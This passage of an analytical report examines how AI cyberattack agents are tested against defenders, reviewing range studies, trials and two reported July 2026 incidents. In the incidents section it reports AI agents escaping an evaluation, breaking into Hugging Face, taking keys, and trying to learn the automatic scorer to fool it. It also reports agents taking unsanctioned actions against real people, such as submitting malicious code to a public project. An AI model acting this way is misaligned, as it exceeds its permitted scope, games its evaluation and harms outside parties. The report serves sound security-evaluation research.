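Keeping some old defenders unchanged would solve this. The evaluator would run each new attacker against the fixed defenders, so that scores stay comparable over time, and against the newest one, so that the test stays challenging and shows whether defence is keeping up. The fixed defenders should use models that anyone can download, since a company can withdraw a model it hosts. Their instructions, tools and head start would also have to stay the same.

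### Twenty runs on two networks

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told an Opus 4.6 attacker to imitate each of five known hacking groups on the same two professional ranges. Four of the groups are linked to Russian or North Korean intelligence services, and one is Chinese and state-sponsored. Each imitation attacked each range twice, once against an Opus 4.6 defender and once against alias2-mini, for 20 runs in total. A run lasted about six hours, including the defender's 30-minute head start.

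All ten attacks on the enterprise range succeeded, by the researchers' count, and none of the ten on the military range did.

Pooling the runs gives a success rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 73%. This rate describes neither range, because attackers always won on one and never on the other. It also depends on how the researchers divided their runs. The same pattern would have given 75% with 15 runs on the enterprise range and five on the military one. Reporting the ranges separately is more informative. Ten successes in ten runs are consistent with true rates from 69% to 100%, and none in ten with rates from 0% to 31%. These intervals apply only to repeated attacks on the same network. The study provides only two cases as evidence about other networks, and more runs on the same ranges would not increase that number.

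The attackers imitated five groups, but the runs are closer to repeated tests of one noisy attacker than to tests of five different ones. Every attacker began with the same scanning and password guessing, and differences appeared only later in successful attacks. None used the traditional stealth methods that some of the real groups are known for.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout mattered most. The military range divides its network into isolated parts, which kept attackers at the edge, while the enterprise range lets them move easily. But the enterprise range also has default passwords on its security tools, and the researchers call changing them the most important defensive action in the study. With only two networks, they can't separate the effect of layout from that of passwords or any other difference between the ranges.

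Time may have mattered as well. The study had no runs without a defender, but in the earlier experiments, an attacker facing no defender needed about 48 hours to take over the military range and about four to take over the enterprise range. Attackers in the new study had about five and a half hours on each. The researchers say longer sessions wouldn't have changed the outcomes, because attackers on the military range had stopped trying new approaches and were repeating scans. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which the attacker did eventually take over that range, although over several sessions.

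The researchers counted a run as a compromise if the attacker took at least three machines or gained control of the domain, and as defended if it took at most one machine. These rules also did not cover two runs that ended with two machines lost. The researchers scored the one on the enterprise range as a win for the attacker and the one on the military range as a successful defence, partly because the defender's session had already ended when the breach happened. Without these two runs, the divide would still be sharp, with nine successes in nine against none in nine.

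Counting the machines attackers took shows a difference between defenders that the win-or-lose score doesn't measure. On the enterprise range, attackers took an average of 4.6 machines against Opus 4.6 and 9.8 against alias2-mini, the smaller model. All five imitated groups took more machines against alias2-mini. If the two defenders were equally good, all five differences would go in the same direction about 6% of the time, so this result is suggestive but not conclusive. Preparation again seems to be the main reason, because alias2-mini didn't change the passwords on the security tools.

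Detection time was a poor predictor of the outcome. The fastest detection in the study took eight minutes, and the attacker in that run later took over all 12 machines. On the enterprise range, three defenders never noticed the attacker. In eight of the ten runs there, the attacker took over the software the defender used to manage its machines, so the attacker's commands looked like ordinary administration.

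### What counts as a successful defence?

The studies so far measure what the attacker took. An older experiment also measured whether the defender kept its services running, and the result depended heavily on the definition of success. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for hacking practice. In each 15-minute match, two AI teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent attacking the other team's machine and one defending its own, so the matches produced 46 pairs of opposing agents. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

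Attackers gained a foothold on 13 of the 46 machines, or 28.3%. Six captured a flag that needed ordinary access, and only one went on to gain full control. The defenders' success rate could be higher or lower than 28.3%, depending on what they had to achieve:

| Definition of successful defence | Machines | p-value compared with 28.3% |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker never got in | 33 of 46 (71.7%) | Not tested |
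| The defender patched at least one flaw | 25 of 46 (54.3%) | 0.019 |
| It also kept all services available | 11 of 46 (23.9%) | 0.81 |
| In addition, the attacker never got in | 7 of 46 (15.2%) | 0.21 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates were the same. Defenders patched flaws significantly more often than attackers broke in, by the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference disappeared when defenders also had to keep their services running. Balassone and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that AI gives attackers an inherent advantage.

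The results don't establish that attack and defence are equally hard. For defenders who had to keep services available, the confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from 14 points in the defender's favour to 22 points in the attacker's, so the true difference could be large in either direction. Breaking into a machine and repairing one are also different tasks, so a higher success rate at repairing doesn't mean that the defender wins when the two compete directly.

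The match-by-match results show little connection between patching a machine and keeping attackers out. Attackers got into eight of the 25 patched machines (32%) and five of the 21 unpatched ones (24%). The rate was probably higher for patched machines because some had flaws that both sides could find easily, and because some patches came too late or fixed the wrong flaw. The patches themselves surely didn't help the attackers. A test that counts patches would have counted those eight machines as successfully defended.

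Defenders also often changed settings that had nothing to do with the flaw, which interrupted their own services and lost them points. Twelve of the 23 matches ended in a draw, and only three of the 11 wins came from captured flags. In the other eight, the winning team kept more of its services running.

People had to redirect agents that went off task and help attackers whose tools failed to open a connection. The 15-minute limit also put attackers at a disadvantage, because they need to complete several steps in order. Hack The Box closed this part of its platform in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the matches with newer models.

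### Antivirus, decoys and simulated operators

Some tests include defences without using an AI agent to run them. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has eight company-like ranges with 156 internal machines, plus a separate set of 15 real web applications. Some ranges have antivirus or similar protection, and some have honeypots. The design also allows for a simulated operator who watches the network and reacts to suspicious behaviour.

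The researchers compared six AI systems, each a model combined with the software that runs it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Codex, the company's coding agent, performed best. It completed 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks, in which the attacker starts with a foothold and tries to spread through the network, and 46.3% when given more detailed hints about the network and its flaws. On the web applications, where it had to find and exploit flaws from outside, it completed 16.1% without hints and 33.0% with them.

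The post-exploitation figure combines ranges that differ in their layouts and flaws as well as their defences, so it doesn't measure the effect of the defences alone. The rise to 46.3% measures how much hints help. Measuring the defences' effect would require matched runs with the protection switched on and off.

The systems' behaviour is more revealing than their average score. When antivirus software blocked an attack, some systems altered it until it got through. They were adapting, but antivirus follows fixed rules and lets an attacker keep experimenting. The same systems also triggered honeypots and left warning signs that a security team could have followed up, so an agent can be good at getting past automatic defences and still be easy to catch.

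Honeypots, or decoy machines, are useful for measuring detection because legitimate users have little reason to touch them, so an alarm from one is stronger evidence of an attack than an odd login. Suppose two of 20 machines are decoys and the attacker enters eight machines at random. It will trigger at least one decoy about 65% of the time. If it recognises and avoids half of the decoys it comes across, that falls to 36%. But a triggered decoy lowers the attacker's success rate only if someone acts on the alarm. If no one responds to alarms during the test, the evaluator should record them separately from the success rate, because a successful attacker may have set off several.

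The AI defenders in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments could also set up decoys, but the defensive actions listed for the professional ranges include none. A fixed decoy is a weaker test than one built during the attack, as in AgentSnare, because an agent that learns to recognise one honeypot product might still fall for decoys made specially for it.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) expanded PACEbench, a set of simulated attacks, to 32 environments in four scenarios. They argue that a test of autonomous attack should examine how an agent adapts to defensive countermeasures as well as whether it can complete every stage. On separate hacking puzzles, the models they tested usually succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, and had trouble fixing errors or changing their approach. That weakness would matter more against a defender,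 because the attacker's first plan may stop working halfway through. However, these models date from January 2026 or earlier, and the experiments AISI later saw on Zero Energy suggest that newer models recover much better.

The same researchers propose a method in which one AI team attacks a system and another repairs it, over repeated rounds. The defender can learn from each attack without having to stop it in progress. This is a promising way to harden a system, but it tests a different skill from responding to an intruder already inside.

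### How adaptive were the defenders?

Most of the AI defenders in these studies could have adapted to the attacker, but few did so in a way that clearly changed the result.

| Test | Time available | What the defence did in response to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | 60 minutes | Little, because the well-placed defenders had closed the network early |
| Professional ranges, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | 5 to 12 hours | Shut the attacker out in one of four runs and detected it in two others |
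| Imitated hacking groups, Balassone and colleagues | About 5.5 hours | Removed the attacker from a mail server in one run, but missed it completely in several others |
| Attack-and-defence matches, Balassone and colleagues | 15 minutes | Mostly repaired flaws, whether or not the attacker had found them |
| AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues | A fixed number of steps | Antivirus and honeypots followed rules, and a simulated operator could react to suspicious behaviour |

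The Opus 4.6 defender on the military range came closest to acting like a security team that investigates and responds. It connected thousands of alerts to one source, blocked that source in several places and kept checking that the block held. But it was responding to where the attack came from, and didn't have to work out the attacker's goal or next move, because the attacker never got far enough to make this necessary.

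The AI defenders also knew that an attack was coming. On MHBench, their instructions included a warning that it would start soon, and on the professional ranges they had half an hour to prepare. In NIST's terms, these were overt tests, whereas a real team may face an intruder who has been inside for weeks. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that the head start is a best case for the defender and that they didn't test an attacker who was already in the network.

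Unlike the defender in the two-path game, none of the defenders that the AI attackers faced remembered previous attempts. The study of imitated groups proposes repeated play, with both sides learning from each round, as future work. In a simple version, the defender would keep its notes after an attack on the enterprise range, and the same attacker would then try again. If the defender had learned that the attacker read passwords in the monitoring logs, the attacker would need another way in the second time.

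## What do the tests say about real attacks?

A successful test shows that an attack of that kind is possible under the test's conditions. For example, the Zero Energy results show that an AI agent can take over a hardened network when nobody responds to the attack, but they don't show that anyone will use an agent this way.

A failed test supports a weaker conclusion than a successful one, because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as too small a budget, poor instructions or a refusal by the model. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran several AI agents on a university network. Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task and found nothing. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, used the same underlying models, and they didn't refuse. Someone who saw only the first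 two results might have concluded that these models couldn't attack a real network.

Findings that AI systems fail at a task also go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded, according to TechInformed, that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans. That conclusion was out of date by December, when AISI reported its Zero Energy results.

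Even an exact success rate doesn't determine how many real breaches will happen. The expected number is

Σᵢ nᵢ pᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of attacks on organisation i and pᵢ is the chance that each one succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time against 900 poorly defended companies and 2% of the time against 100 well-defended ones. A hundred attacks on companies chosen at random would cause about 45 breaches. If the attackers went only for the well-defended companies, perhaps because those hold the most valuable data, the same hundred attacks would cause two. Tests can help estimate p, but n depends on what attackers want, what they can afford and whom they choose.

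### From chatbots to agents

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people with limited hacking skills. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not. Participants attempted three attack chains, each an attack from start to finish.

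AI access made little measurable difference. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Refusals were part of the reason AI didn't help more. Half of the participants with AI access received at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

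RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents using Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers' instructions to the agents contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

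The agents in this comparison ran on newer models than the chatbots and could carry out an attack themselves, whereas a chatbot could only advise a person. The results don't separate the effects of these two differences. One agent also built on progress that a different model had left on the target, so some of the times and costs may be lower than on a fresh system.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. That is plausible, given how simple the instructions were, but researchers, not novices, ran the agents. A novice might not notice a stuck process, or might believe an agent that wrongly reports success. A second trial with people like the original participants would test whether novices can do it.

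The targets were passive, and the researchers no longer think such tests are enough. They say that agents now solve the puzzles too easily for the scores to be informative, and that AI may be helping defenders, which a test of attack alone can't measure. They acknowledge that tests with active defenders cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

### A university network of 8,000 machines

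Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with ten security professionals on a real network of about 8,000 machines, the computer science systems of a large research university. Each participant received a student-level account, and the professionals worked for up to ten hours. The researchers ran two versions of the ARTEMIS agent for 16 hours and scored the first ten hours. One version used GPT-5, and the other used a mixture of models.

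Each weakness earned points for its technical difficulty and severity. Three agents, including the two that refused, found nothing. The table gives results for the best human and the AI agents that found weaknesses. It also gives the agents' success rates on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where the researchers list them.

| Tester | Valid findings | Score | Place out of 15 | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
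| Best human | 13 | 111.4 | 1 | – |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 95.2 | 2 | – |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 | 48.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 | – |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 23.6 | 14 | 35% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 | 45.9% |

The puzzle results did not predict performance on the university's real network well. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS and CyAgent solved almost the same share of puzzles, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high on the network. CyAgent also did slightly better on the network with Claude Sonnet 4 than with GPT-5, although GPT-5 had been clearly better on the puzzles. That slight lead could easily be chance, because each version attacked the network only once. The researchers say their samples were too small for meaningful significance tests.

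The scoring favoured complicated attacks, but a criminal would normally prefer an easy one. One professional had 13 valid findings and the highest severity score, but came fourth because their attacks were simpler. The better ARTEMIS version would still rank high if complexity didn't count, coming second on severity alone and third on the number of valid findings.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour to run, barely less than the $60 an hour for a professional. The abstract compares that $60 with the $18 an hour that some versions cost, but the $18 version came seventh.

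ARTEMIS also made more mistakes than the professionals. Nearly a fifth of the reports from its better version and almost half of those from the other were invalid, while eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid reports. In one case, ARTEMIS mistook a web page that appeared after a failed login for proof that it had logged in. On a defended network, an attacker that made a mistake like this would waste time and might try things that attract attention.

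The researchers then asked the GPT-5 version to look for four weaknesses that humans had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They gave it up to two hours at each of five hint levels, and it found all four at least once. It could exploit these weaknesses but hadn't recognised them earlier, so a person giving it hints could have helped it find more.

The trial used a real network, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that the network would otherwise have blocked. The trial therefore shows what ARTEMIS and the professionals could find, but not how far they would have got against the university's normal defences. Reports on future trials could include the number of these approvals for each tester, which would give a rough idea of who would have been stopped and how early.

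### Two trials on government systems

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an attack on a copy of the institute's own research platform, which runs on a commercial cloud service. The copy had the same defences as the real system but no real users or data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. AISI's staff tested three methods over two weeks: a model reading the source code, an agent attacking on its own, and a security researcher steering the model and approving each action.

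The autonomous agent and the steered model both found a serious, previously unknown flaw. Exploiting it took five steps and gave an ordinary user access to other users' work. One model found the whole route for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other credentials. This comes close to a test in which a monitor records alerts but nobody acts on them. To estimate whether a security team could have stopped the attack, an evaluator would need to know which of the five steps came before the first alert. The alerts may also have been easier to raise than usual, because one was for unexpected traffic from a test system with no real users.

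In the UK government's larger trial, teams looked for weaknesses without attacking anything. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how teams from nine government organisations spent a month using AI models to examine publicly available government code. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. The organisations have fixed all the critical findings and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

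An AI can find a weakness that an attacker could not use to break in. Some of the weaknesses were already harmless because of other protections, and AISI found in its own trial that many of the flaws a model rated "critical" from source code were minor or impossible to exploit. Still, the government code had been checked extensively before publication, and serious flaws remained. This is good evidence that real organisations have weaknesses for AI to find, and it also shows defenders using the same ability to fix them.

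### Two incidents in July 2026

An unplanned attack gives better evidence about real defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a summary on a personal website, dates the first recovered action to 9 July. The agents reached Hugging Face's live systems on Saturday, 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. They had been inside for about two and a half days.

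According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's defences limited the damage by refusing 84 operations against its stores of passwords and keys, but the agents still obtained 136 keys. The company found no sign that the agents had altered any software it supplied to users.

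Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company noticed the attack when an AI system that sorts its security alerts linked several of them. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face also used AI in the investigation, analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. Its experience supports RAND's argument that tests should measure what AI does for defenders.

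OpenAI took longer to notice what its own agents were doing. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, but that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, received another internal alert on 19 July, and found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible. Since the first alert came before the break-in, the failure was at least partly in how staff responded.

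Zero Energy had left open whether AI agents could get past a working security team. This incident shows that they can spend days inside a real company before its defenders remove them. But few attackers could repeat the conditions, because about 700 agents took part and an unreleased research model did most of the work. Forlini adds that some agents had far larger token budgets than those in OpenAI's public products.

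In another respect, the outcome may understate the danger, because a criminal with the agents' access could have sent real destructive commands. The independent investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, a Hugging Face employee says that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud service was only a simulation.

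The second incident came from AISI's own tests later that month. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it.

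The activity began on 25 July and triggered an alert on 28 July. AISI had stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. It found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. The maintainer's refusal is a single result, and a busier or less suspicious person might have accepted the code. The refusal also shows that people outside the target organisation can act as defenders, which none of AISI's three ranges tests.

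The rate of ten runs in 122 does not estimate how often agents would do this in ordinary use, because AISI deliberately used permissive settings. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to treat going outside the permitted scope as the only way to solve the task.

### The attacks nobody reports

Known incidents are those that somebody noticed and disclosed. Suppose AI agents carry out 100 intrusions, half of them noisy and half quiet. If defenders notice 80% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones, they know of 45 intrusions, 40 of them noisy. A researcher who studied only the known cases would conclude that almost 90% of AI intrusions are noisy, when the true figure is 50%.

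Known incidents can also make attackers look more successful than they are, because organisations have little reason to announce attacks that failed to get in and may not report them. Successful attacks that go unnoticed are missing too, so nobody can tell from the known incidents alone whether that record overstates or understates attackers' success overall.

Several disclosures close together don't necessarily mean that incidents have become more common. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The attack had given every developer a reason to search its records, which may explain the timing. AISI began checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

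What the public learns about real attacks also depends on who can see the attacker's records. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes an earlier campaign against roughly 30 organisations, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The public knows about it from a report by Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had records of the campaign.

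### Do tests overstate or understate the danger?

The best reason to think tests overstate real ability is that usually nobody responds to the attack. The evidence for this is fairly good. In the ARTEMIS trial, staff let through actions that the network would normally have blocked, and in AISI's cloud trial, the better monitoring system detected some of the agent's behaviour. AI defenders have also kept attackers' scores at zero on some ranges, though often by closing the network before the attack.

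The small size of test networks is a weaker reason. A large network is harder to search, and on the university's systems, Codex and CyAgent lost track of the overall goal and did only superficial work. But a large network also offers more ways in. The ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses in the university's systems, most of which only one or two of them noticed, and each found at least one critical weakness that gave system or administrator access.

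Tests rarely penalise attackers for noisy actions, and real defenders may also be slow to respond to them. Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed. An ideal defender might have evicted the agents after the first few suspicious failures, but they stayed for two and a half days. The basic alerting in AISI's cloud trial detected nothing. An evaluator who assumes that defenders respond swiftly to every mistake would therefore probably underestimate real attackers.

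Tests may understate the danger because real attacks can involve human help and larger budgets. The hint trials with ARTEMIS are direct evidence that a knowledgeable person can get more from an agent. In AISI's earlier ranges, models made more progress as their token limits rose, and the Hugging Face attack used far more agents than a typical test. People have already directed AI in real attacks. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes one such case, the campaign that Anthropic reported, in which semi-autonomous agents worked with minimal human direction.

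Attackers can also choose among many targets. Suppose an agent has only a 2% chance of success against a defended company, and each attempt costs $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. A thousand attempts would cause about 20 breaches, at an average cost of $8,400 each. An evaluator who ran 12 tests would have a 78% chance of seeing no successes. The estimate of 20 breaches assumes that companies don't warn one another after the first few attacks, because warnings would lower later success rates.

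Some of those targets would be much easier than a hardened range. Every professional found a way into the university network, and IAPS warns that hospitals and schools may struggle to keep up because they lack resources. Tests on hardened ranges therefore probably understate the danger to weaker organisations. These examples don't show how many organisations are that weak, because one university and nine parts of the British government are not a random sample.

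### What a planning model can add

A planning model can show which of these uncertainties matters most. In a very simple one, an attack takes T hours, the defender has a probability h of detecting it in each hour, and the security team evicts the attacker R hours after detection. If the attack takes longer than the response, the attacker succeeds when nobody detects it in the first T − R hours. The probability is

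P(success) = (1 − h)^(T − R)

If T is no greater than R, the attacker always succeeds. The table compares a 15-hour attack with a 5-hour one. Those durations are close to GPT-6.2 Astra's median and fastest times on Zero Energy, but the detection and response figures are invented.

| Time to evict after detection | 15-hour attack, h = 2% | 15-hour attack, h = 10% | 5-hour attack, h = 2% | 5-hour attack, h = 10% |
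|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 23% | 92% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 94% | 73% | 100% | 100% |

Against the 15-hour attack, better detection lowers the attacker's success by 52 points if the team responds in an hour, but by only 21 points if it takes 12 hours. Against the 5-hour attack, better detection makes no difference for the slower team, because the attack is over before the team acts. So even without knowing the exact value of h, an organisation with a slow team should measure its response time before it pays for better detection.

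The same kind of comparison can help testers choose defenders for the next test. A fuller model would let the attacker move more slowly to avoid detection, but someone would then have to measure how much each extra hour lowers the chance of being detected.

We can't get the real values of h and R from the model, and the known incidents provide very little information about them. Hugging Face took about 60 hours to remove the agents from its systems. If the chance of removal is the same in every hour and this intrusion was typical, the confidence interval method used for test results gives an average time to removal of anywhere from about 16 hours to 99 days. That range probably overstates how quickly defenders remove intruders, because it comes from an intrusion that somebody noticed.
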